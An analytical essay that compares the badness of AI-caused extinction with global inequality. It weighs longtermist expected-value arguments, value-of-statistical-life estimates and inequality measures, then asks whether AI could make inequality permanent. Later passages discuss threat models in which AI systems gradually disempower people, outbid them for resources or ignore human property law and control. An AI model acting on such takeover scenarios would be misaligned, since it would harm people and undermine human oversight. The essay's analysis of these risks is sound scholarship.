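In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. One alleged mistake is treating a change in the total risk over a very long period as a small change. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity needs a risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

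In an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that there only has to be some chance that humanity reaches this low level of risk, whether or not the person reducing today's risk brings it about. He noted that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so such low risks do occur. He thought a chance of one in a million would be enough for Bostrom's estimate to work. This seems too generous to Bostrom, because a one-in-a-million chance of 10<sup>16</sup> lives reduces his hundred million expected lives to a hundred. But Ord's own best guess is much higher, and a 1% chance would give a million expected lives.

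Another alleged mistake is to ignore other extinction risks. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. On their most favourable model, this would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. They assumed humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad instead assumed a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, and let the spending affect only this century. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. On another of their models, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

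Work on AI risk does better in Thorstad's formula because estimates of the risk are much higher. Assume again that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1% of its level. If AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction this century, roughly Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophe by 2070, the work would cost $100 per year of life. At a 10% chance, it would cost $50. So even without lasting safety, AI work might match the best health charities, but it would not be thousands of times better. These results depend on the guess about how much $250 billion would reduce the risk.

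Thorstad also criticises longtermists for assuming that people will fill whatever space they have. Fertility is already below replacement in most rich countries. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman worldwide, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Extinction would then prevent about three or four times as many lives as it would end, instead of millions of times as many.

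The larger numbers might still be too high even if people settled space. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on health with spending it on preventing extinction, assuming that people would spread through space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction was the better use of the money if the later risk of extinction was below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad assumed that each colony would grow for a thousand years before sending out more ships, that threshold fell to about 0.15%.

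Ord answers that allowing for a permanent decline in population would hardly change the expected number of future lives. If decline had a 90% chance and the larger future a 10% chance, that number would fall only about tenfold. Thorstad also leaves digital people out of his population estimates, although their numbers would not depend on how many children anyone wanted. Nobody knows whether digital people could exist and have lives as good as ours, but if they could, advanced AI could make the future population much larger than any forecast of births suggests.

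Ord objects to the word "mistakes" because Thorstad disagrees with longtermists about the facts, not about how to add up well-being. Ord is right about the word, but a wrong assumption about how long humanity will last can distort the answer as badly as a mistake in adding up well-being. This assumption accounts for most of the gap between AI and a social reform.

### Tiny chances of vast value

The ranking also depends on ethics. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead holds that it is important that people exist in the future, that extra periods of flourishing do not diminish in value, that future benefits should count no less than present ones, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority.

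His answer about gambles is the hardest to accept. Suppose one button is certain to save a million lives, while another has one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of making 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives possible. The second button has the higher expected value by a factor of 10<sup>26</sup>, but it will almost certainly do nothing. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to press the second button.

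Bentham's Bulldog accepts this kind of reasoning and adds that the far future might contain infinite value. A commenter replied that every action leaves some chance of infinite value. We could then no longer use expected value to rank actions, as with Schwitzgebel's infinite universe.

Refusing all such gambles is awkward too. Imagine someone who will always accept a 1% smaller chance of success if success would save a thousand times as many lives. Each trade looks sensible, but after a thousand trades the chance of success is about one in 23,000, and further trades can make it as small as one likes. To avoid ending up at the second button, they must refuse a trade that looks just as good as the one before. For reasons like this, Greaves and MacAskill are willing to consider that we should be fanatical after all.

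Their other reply, that the relevant probabilities may not be tiny, is more convincing for AI. If a society cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, and there is a 10% chance that lasting safety follows, its effort has a one-in-500 chance of securing the long-term future. People routinely insure against less likely events. A single donor is much less likely to make the difference, but so is a single voter, and we don't usually call voting fanatical. The case for reducing AI risk depends on fanaticism only if lasting safety is extremely unlikely, or if it rests on remote possibilities such as galaxies full of digital people.

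In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp reject the longtermist method of multiplying speculative probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. They object that longtermists use it to treat existential risks as "categorically more important than present harms". Unlike the odds of a coin toss, experts' estimates about AI are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so the results look more precise than they are.

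That is a good reason to distrust the figure of 4,000, but a weaker reason to distrust the ranking. Even if the chance of lasting safety were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth would still be worth six times as much as the reform. Someone who ignores the far future because the numbers are uncertain is also making a judgement about it, by giving it a weight of zero.

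### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Schwitzgebel's worry that nobody knows which actions would improve the distant future is an example of what philosophers call cluelessness. In its simplest form, cluelessness is harmless because the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road may change whom she meets and so which children are born. Those children might include a tyrant, but they are just as likely to include someone who stops a tyrant.

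The problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm from a project. Alignment research might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also make AI products reliable enough for companies to put them in charge of more things sooner. Suppose reasonable estimates of a project's effect range from raising the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points to lowering it by 0.2. If 10<sup>24</sup> future lives are at stake, the expected effect ranges from losing 10<sup>21</sup> lives to saving 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and the donor still doesn't know whether to fund the project.

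Greaves and MacAskill consider five versions of the problem, including the arbitrariness of precise probabilities and people's dislike of unknown odds, and conclude that none defeats their argument. They say that if we don't yet know what works, we can pay for research to find out, or invest the money until we know. Neither option helps much if superintelligence arrives before we have the answers.

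Long-run claims about inequality are at least as uncertain as those about AI. A land reform could lead to centuries of stable democracy, or it could start a civil war. However, we can often observe its effects on the first generation. If nobody can foresee effects beyond a century, we have to compare the two problems by their effects within that century.

### Do later people, or people who may never exist, count?

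One way to limit the influence of the future is to give benefits less weight the later they come. If their value falls by 1% a year, the entire future, however safe, is worth only about 1.6 times as much as the present century. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% is then worth about 0.03*v*, less than the 0.05*v* from the reform. If the value falls by only 0.1% a year, the same cut in risk is worth about 0.2*v*, four times as much as the reform.

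Economists commonly discount future benefits at several per cent a year, partly because later people may be richer or may never exist. Many philosophers reject discounting a benefit merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would count for as much as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years, although those deaths would be no less painful.

A more popular objection to the argument from future lives is the person-affecting view, which holds that we make the world better by improving people's lives, not by adding happy people. If humanity dies out, the trillions who might have lived never exist, so they aren't deprived of anything. Extinction would still be terrible for everyone it killed, but without counting the lost future lives, it would no longer be thousands of times worse than inequality.

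The far future can still matter on person-affecting views. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Theron Pummer defends a version on which we have a moral duty to avoid creating lives insofar as they contain suffering, but no duty to create happy ones. On such a view, a vast future full of misery is much worse than an empty one. The Global Priorities Institute therefore argues that strong longtermism can hold even if extinction would not be so bad, because people can still make a future full of bad lives less likely by guiding the development of superintelligence. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, describes a similar argument, which assumes a large future population and concerns how to make those people's lives better.

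That argument has its own difficulty, the non-identity problem. Almost any large reform changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who exists. Suppose a wealth tax in 2030 makes the people of 2330 better off than the people who would otherwise have lived then. Without the tax, those better-off people would never have been born. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives the tax no credit for making anyone in 2330 better off, as long as the people who would otherwise have lived would have had lives worth living.

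So on strict views of this kind, most of the long-run benefits of greater equality and of human survival don't count. The main exception is preventing lives of suffering, which is still a reason to worry about a badly aligned superintelligence or a permanent tyranny. Someone who holds such a view, and thinks the most likely AI catastrophe is one that simply kills everyone, has to compare that catastrophe with inequality by their effects on the eight billion people already alive.

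## How do the two compare if only people now alive count?

If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, eight billion people would lose an average of about forty years of life. Reducing the risk of that loss could justify a lot of spending even if future generations counted for nothing. Governments already have a way to decide how much, because they weigh money against small risks of death when they set rules for roads or air pollution.

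### The price of a small risk

Their method relies on the value of a statistical life, the amount per death prevented that governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks. Many estimates come from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. Suppose 100,000 workers each want an extra $100 a year to accept a one-in-100,000 greater chance of dying that year. On average, one more of them will die, and together they will receive an extra $10 million. That figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

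The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will come at some point in the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time at roughly 5% of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the most they should pay to remove the whole 1% risk, which nobody knows how to do.

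The multiplication also becomes less reliable as the risk grows. It implies that avoiding a 50% risk of death is worth $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. Even a 1% risk is much larger than the risks most workers face in the jobs used to make the estimates.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, or roughly 0.3% of the population. People responded by cutting back on travel, shopping and work, and the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous, he suggests, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admits that the analogy is limited and that 4% may not have been the right amount. The cases also differ because people had good reason to think that staying at home in April 2020 made them safer, while nobody has an equally dependable way to avoid being killed by a superintelligence.

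### How much would be worth spending?

In Jones's model, people decide what share of their income to spend on safety over the next ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. In his baseline, he assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, and that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained.

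Jones calculates that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
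| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran ten million simulations with random values. For example, the starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed varied from none to all. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the simulations, and the average best amount was 8.1%. In a third of them, the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, spending at least 1% was best in 86.5% of the simulations. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't the probability that such spending would be wise.

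The results are also hard to reconcile with the figure of $100,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at most. Jones appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of the lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption count, his baseline justifies no spending. By a rough recalculation, some spending is then worthwhile in only about 15% of the simulations, or about half of them if the risk can be as high as 10%.

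So Jones's claim that 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios looks doubtful. The value of a statistical life still provides a simple test. At $10 million for each of about 340 million Americans, spending $100 billion is worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least one in 34,000. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, "straightforward to justify". Under his baseline it fails this test, because the first $100 billion would lower the risk by only about one in 80,000. If the starting risk were 5% and nothing else changed, the same money would lower it by about one in 17,000 and be worth twice what it cost.

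### What if AI also lengthens lives?

These calculations assume that people will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept to have it. He assumed that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but with a one-time chance of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under the common assumption that it loses value fairly fast, the future in Jones's model is worth 325 units if growth stays at 2% and 342 if it rises to 10%. A 95% chance of 342 is worth about as much as a certain 325, so people should accept a risk of at most 5%. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit to only 7%, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. Jones's slides give the example of a fourth flat-screen television.

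However, an AI that could speed up growth this much might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years and the future would be worth 458 units. People should then accept a risk of up to 29%. Longer lives matter so much because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra television does. In the model, people also don't care whether they die of cancer or are killed by an AI.

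Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also notes that many people think a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. In *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, Houlden (2024) extends one of Jones's simpler models to include ordinary growth after people switch the AI off. This weakens the case for taking large risks, since people would still get richer without the AI.

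Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case old age. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

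This limit assumes that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If they discount future years at 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%. If they don't discount future years, but AI adds only 20 years to their lives, it falls to 33%. The limit also assumes that the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it. When Bostrom allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best plan is often to wait, though usually for less than ten years unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people.

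Bostrom's argument ought to appeal most to older people, who have less to lose and might not live to see a later launch. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, isn't persuaded, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Even if only people now alive count, whether to hurry or delay AI depends on its possible benefits as well as the harm it could do. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. But to compare AI catastrophe with inequality, we only need to know how bad each would be.

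### Inequality on the same scale

Economists have compared deaths and low incomes on a common scale. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) combines countries' consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single measure of welfare. The same approach gives a rough comparison between inequality and extinction.

Research finds that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income. On a logarithmic scale, tripling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being whatever they started with. If one person has $10,000 a year and another has $90,000, their average well-being is therefore the same as if each had $30,000, which is three times $10,000 and a third of $90,000. Sharing their money equally would give each $50,000, so it would do as much good as raising both incomes from $30,000 to $50,000.

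The mean log deviation, or *L*, measures this gain. It is the logarithm of the mean income minus the mean of the logarithms of everyone's income. For these two people it is 0.51, the natural logarithm of 50/30. *Global Inequality and Economic Growth*, a World Bank paper by Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner (2025), reports a value of 0.72 for the whole world in 2024. Sharing the world's income equally, without reducing it, would do slightly more good than doubling everyone's income, which would produce a gain of 0.69. Each person would get about €1,200 a month, according to the World Inequality Lab's figures.

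To compare this with death, we need the value of a year of life, *u*, on the same scale. An extra 1% of income adds about 0.01 to the logarithm, so a year of life worth six times a year's consumption has a *u* of 6. Jones gets this figure for the United States by dividing $10 million by 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes.

Poorer people would pay a smaller multiple of their consumption for an extra year of life. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) estimated *u* for 101 countries in 2019, starting from a slightly lower American figure and assuming that *u* rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Someone who consumes a twentieth as much as an American therefore has a *u* about 3 lower, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The estimates were about 5 for the United States, just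 under 2 for Ethiopia and 2.7 on average.

Now take any period of *T* years. Inequality costs each person *L* × *T* on average, and dying at the start of the period costs *u* × *T*. If everyone has a probability *p* of dying at the start, the expected cost is *p* × *u* × *T*. The two costs are equal when *p* = *L*/*u*:

| Value of a year of life (*u*) | Where the value comes from | Chance of extinction as bad as world inequality |
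|---|---|---|
| 2 | Roughly Ethiopia | 36% |
| 2.7 | Average of 101 countries | 27% |
| 5 | United States, Adhami and colleagues | 14% |
| 6 | United States, Jones | 12% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the comparison depends on the probability of catastrophe. If *u* is 2.7 and the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%, world inequality is about 27 times as large a problem as AI for people now alive. At 5%, inequality is about five times as large. At Irving's 50%, AI is nearly twice as large.

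The gap is also limited. Even if everyone were certain to die at the start of the period, extinction would be only about four times as bad for people now alive as world inequality over the same years, or eight times if *u* is 6. The ratio can't reach the thousands or millions that come from counting future generations, however likely extinction is. Someone who cares only about people now alive can still think AI is the larger problem, but only if they think catastrophe is fairly likely.

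How long inequality lasts also matters. If people now alive have 40 years left, but the world would become equal in ten years anyway, today's inequality does them only a quarter as much harm. With *u* at 2.7, the break-even chance of extinction falls from 27% to about 7%.

### What the sum leaves out

Perfect equality would reduce the world's total income, because people would have less reason to work. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an equal world would have higher average well-being than the present one as long as it kept more than about half of today's total income. That leaves room for a large loss, but no country has tried anything close to perfect equality.

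National governments also cannot achieve most of the possible gain, because differences between countries account for 0.487 of the 0.72 and differences within countries for only 0.233. If incomes became perfectly equal within each country at no cost, but the gaps between countries stayed the same, the gain would match that from removing a 4% to 12% chance of extinction, depending on *u*.

Global inequality has already fallen a good deal. *L* fell from almost 1 in 1990 to 0.72 in 2024, mainly because China and other populous Asian countries grew faster than rich ones. With *u* at 2.7, this fall is worth about as much as removing a 10% chance that everyone dies. Few people would describe it that way, perhaps because it happened gradually and nobody planned it as a single project.

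The calculation uses income because many people own nothing or owe more than they own, and it can't use wealth directly when zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Wealth is much more unequal than income worldwide, but it affects living standards mainly through what it lets people buy. Garcia Rojas and colleagues also rely on household surveys, which often miss the highest incomes and, in many poorer countries, record spending instead of income. Both problems tend to understate income inequality.

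The calculation also understates the harm of inequality because it counts only what people can buy. It leaves out the shame of low status, the political power of the rich, and the lives that poverty cuts short. There is no agreed way to convert a billionaire's influence over tax law into units of well-being, so someone who sees political equality as the main issue has good reason to think these break-even figures are too low.

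Some people will also object to the values of *u*, under which a year of an Ethiopian's life counts for less than half as much as a year of an American's because Americans are richer. Giving every life the American value of 5 or 6 would lower the break-even chance of extinction to between 12% and 14%, which would make AI look relatively more important.

The assumption that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption affects both sides of the comparison. With that assumption, people in Jones's earlier paper should accept a 35% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth, even if AI does nothing for their health. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as in his main examples, they should accept a much lower risk. But equality would also do more good, because an extra dollar would help the poor even more relative to the rich.

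### What would more money achieve?

According to *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026), the poorest half of the world's people account for 12% of consumption, and people in the richest tenth consume on average about 18 times as much as people in the poorest half. A yearly transfer of 1% of the world's consumption from the richest tenth to the poorest half would therefore raise the poorest half's consumption by about 8% and lower the richest tenth's by about 2%.

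If *u* is 2.7 and none of the money is lost, this would do as much good for people now alive as removing a 1.4% chance that everyone dies. If the rich gave the same money to AI safety instead, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to do as much good. That would be impossible if the risk were only 1%. If the risk were 5%, the money would have to remove almost a third of it, and if it were 50%, only about 3% of it.

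Campaigners don't have to pay for such a transfer themselves. A campaign with a one-in-a-thousand chance of securing it for the rest of people's lives would be worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 70,000. A cheap campaign with a real chance of changing tax or aid policy might therefore compete with AI safety research, even if both were likely to fail.

At smaller scales, the answer depends on who is spending the money. An American agency that uses $10 million per life should spend $1 billion on AI safety if this lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. A donor who could buy bed nets instead would need a much larger reduction. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.025 lives saved per $100, or $4,000 per life, $1 billion spent on bed nets would save 250,000 people. AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 32,000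 to save as many people now alive.

In the Global Priorities Institute's example, $1 billion of alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the research would save an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each. It would pass the agency's test by a factor of 34 but do only a third as much good per dollar as the bed nets. Once everyone at risk of malaria had a net, though, the research might be the better use of the next billion dollars.

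All of this depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk. In the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a post about Jones's work, one reader asked what Jones had assumed about this and added that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Jones's simulations include the possibility that safety spending has no effect, but not that it increases the risk. If some of the spending helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, a larger budget could lead to more deaths, and a donor would need to identify the harmful projects before comparing the rest with bed nets.

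## Could AI make inequality permanent?

So far, each generation has had another chance to reduce wealth inequality. If AI took that chance away, inequality could become permanent too, and one of the main differences between the two problems would disappear.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the best-known argument that AI could make inequality permanent. It revives the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that fortunes tend to concentrate from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In his account, only strong redistribution, or a shock such as a war or a spendthrift heir, interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work.

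### Machines that need workers

Capital here means factories, computers, tools and everything else productive except labour. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In rich countries it has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, even though owners have accumulated far more capital over the centuries.

Trammell and Patel explain this by saying that labour and capital have been complements. A worker gains a lot from a first hammer but little from a third. Suppose a country has 100 machines that each earn their owners $10 a day, while its workers earn $2,000 a day between them. The owners get $1,000, a third of the total income of $3,000. If they double the number of machines but there are too few workers to run them all properly, total income might rise to $3,600 while each machine earns only $4. The owners then get $800 and the workers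 get $2,800. When the rich accumulated capital in such an economy, much of the benefit went to everyone else.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms switch between workers and machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. As owners accumulate more capital, their share of income grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

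### Machines that don't

Full automation means that machines can do all work. In the example, each extra machine would then be as useful as the ones before it and would still earn $10 a day. Doubling the number of machines would give the owners $2,000 out of $4,000, or half of all income, and after ten doublings they would get 99.8%.

The workers in this example still earn $2,000 a day. The capital share can therefore get close to 1 without anybody's wages falling, as long as income from machines grows without limit and income from work does not. But wages could also fall, because nobody has to pay a worker more than the price of a machine that does the same job.

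Once nearly all income comes from capital, it is about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every kind of capital earned the same return, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. (Estimates of American wealth inequality vary, and one of those mentioned earlier is 0.85.)

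Some kinds of capital would gain much more than others. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Cheap houses aren't used to make robots, so they would gain less than company shares. But the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1%, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9. Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated.

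Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at "say, 0.95", which is an illustration and not a forecast from a model. A village of 100 people would have that Gini if five of them split all the income equally. They say the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### How the gap would widen

Inequality would stay at that level only if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Suppose one family has $10 million and another $100,000 when full automation arrives. The richer family earns 10% a year and reinvests nine tenths of it, so its fortune grows by 9% a year. The poorer family earns 8% and reinvests half, so its savings grow by 4%.

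After fifty years the richer family has about $744 million and the poorer one about $711,000. The poorer family is seven times as rich as before, but the richer family's fortune has gone from 100 times the size of theirs to about 1,050 times. After a century it is about 11,000 times as large. Today the poorer family's children might close some of the gap by getting good jobs or starting a company, but under full automation machines do those jobs and can start companies too.

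The rich already have access to investments that other people don't. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and only large investors can easily buy into them. AI might help small savers pool their money and get similar returns, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns would disappear. They also expect families to use trusts, and perhaps AI systems that keep commitments reliably, to stop heirs from squandering their inheritance.

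When people are born could matter as much as how much they save. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines that money grows a thousandfold in a year early in an AI boom and that everyone gets a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later. People born after the boom would miss that chance, so the widest gap could be between generations. Alexander also considers whether large families might break up great fortunes, since a couple with four children who each have four children would have their fortune split among sixteen grandchildren. He doubts this would be enough, because some plutocrats would have few heirs.

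Full automation would also weaken most of the forces that reduced inequality in the past. If Waldenström is right, ordinary people caught up in the twentieth century by saving out of their wages, and without wages they would have much less to save. A plague that killed half the workforce would no longer raise the survivors' wages if robots did all the work. And governments that could fight with machines would have less reason to reward ordinary people for their sacrifices in war.

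The gap between countries accounts for most of the world's income inequality. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing modern equipment for an underused workforce, as China did. Trammell and Patel think this catch-up growth would slow or end once investors no longer needed workers. Oil and minerals might help some poor countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in the developing world.

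### Would the owners really get everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise the capital share a great deal, but thinks a share of 100% needs extreme assumptions. He explains that people stop adding machines when the next one wouldn't earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value every year, mainly because newer models are better, and savers might want a 3% return. Each new machine would then have to earn 33% of its price a year, or its full price about every three years, even when machines were plentiful and land or energy was scarce. If it couldn't, capital would stop accumulating, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

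The progress that makes old chips obsolete also lets investors buy more computing power for the same money, so this obstacle may be smaller than it looks. Incomes could also become extremely unequal without all income going to capital. If capital received 80% of income and the wealthiest people also earned the highest wages, the American income Gini would be roughly 0.65, slightly above South Africa's record. The 20% still going to workers matters more for bargaining power than for income inequality, because people who still do some essential work can threaten to stop.

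Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects people to keep finding work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later only 1% did, and most of the rest had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) predicts that people will still prefer humans to robots for some things, such as podcasts, art and sex, however good the robots become. If material goods were almost free, the rich might spend most of their money on what other people provide, and the share of income going to workers could even rise.

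Trammell and Patel allow for this by defining full automation to require machine-made alternatives good enough that customers don't move most of their spending to the human versions. Nobody knows whether the alternatives to live music or companionship will be that good. But in podcasting, Thompson's favourite example, a few stars have most of the listeners. An economy of human performers might keep the labour share high and still leave most people with little income from work.

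### States that no longer need their people

L Rudolf L, whose essay prompted Alexander's, worried more about who would hold power than about the size of fortunes. Since the Industrial Revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class, so even selfish rulers have had reasons to educate people and allow them some freedom. If machines did all the work, rulers would lose those reasons, and a general strike would no longer threaten them. In his best case, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but hardly anyone can change their position or the world by their own efforts.

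*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because all three need people to function. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies mostly employ people to make what other people want. Governments need taxpayers with incomes and police officers who will turn up for work.

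They expect competition to erode this influence even if no AI plots to take over, because companies that wait for human approval will lose to faster rivals. A government that taxes AI profits would no longer depend on a well-educated workforce, and ministers would rely on AI systems to draft laws that few people understand. The companies that gain from this could spend some of the proceeds persuading politicians and the public to let it continue.

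Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over what the economy produces or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, which could end in human extinction, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared people's future position with that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new industrial wealth went to others. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share of the machines' output forever. His analogy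 partly supports the idea that they would, since the aristocrats lost their dominance but did not starve.

Some evidence supports the idea that states treat people well because they need them. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens than those funded by taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. Modern democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and are mostly too old to fight, but who vote. Institutions can evidently keep serving people who are no longer economically useful, though nobody has tested this in a country where almost no one was useful.

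The prediction also depends on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios of this kind assume technology progresses without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled when hospitals, power stations or armies still needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power.

Trammell and Patel think citizens might keep political power even under full automation. People can have power because others need them, but also because they could cause great damage, and AI may spread the ability to do damage very widely. They compare democracy with physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and now requires deliberate exercise. Societies would likewise have to make a deliberate effort to maintain popular control. In the comments on their essay, Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more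 than they threaten states that run on machines. If ordinary people could threaten such a state effectively, he argued, it would have a reason to keep them few in number and under close control. This is a serious weakness in Trammell and Patel's suggestion, since the threat of an epidemic would give voters little protection.

### Who would command the machines?

A small group could also take power suddenly. A would-be dictator today needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some soldiers and police may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Robot soldiers would obey whoever had the authority to command them. They could also make a revolution much easier to suppress, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

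Alexander asks whose orders an AI should follow when its developer and the government disagree. If it follows the developer's, a few managers could end up with a private army. He suggests that a polite letter from the White House might get companies to put the government first. That would protect voters only while the government answered to them. Competition is another safeguard, because companies and countries with AIs of similar strength cannot easily overthrow one another.

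Someone could seize power in this way without already being rich and then take everyone else's wealth, so a wealth tax would not stop them.

### Would people still own anything?

In *Dos Capital* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but finds the assumptions absurd. Trammell and Patel mostly assume that people will still own the capital and manage it sensibly when machines can outthink them, and that somebody will enforce property rights indefinitely.

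If the law lets AIs own property, the wealth of an AI that invests better than any person and spends nothing on itself would outgrow every human fortune, by the same arithmetic that separated the two families. Forbidding AIs to own anything would make it hard for them to do business, and a superintelligence may ignore the law anyway. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law in such a world to waving a crayoned "I OWN YOU" sign at the sea. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises people who expect to exchange their shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. Thompson finds it odd that such a capable AI would still submit to human control and to the property laws of 2025.

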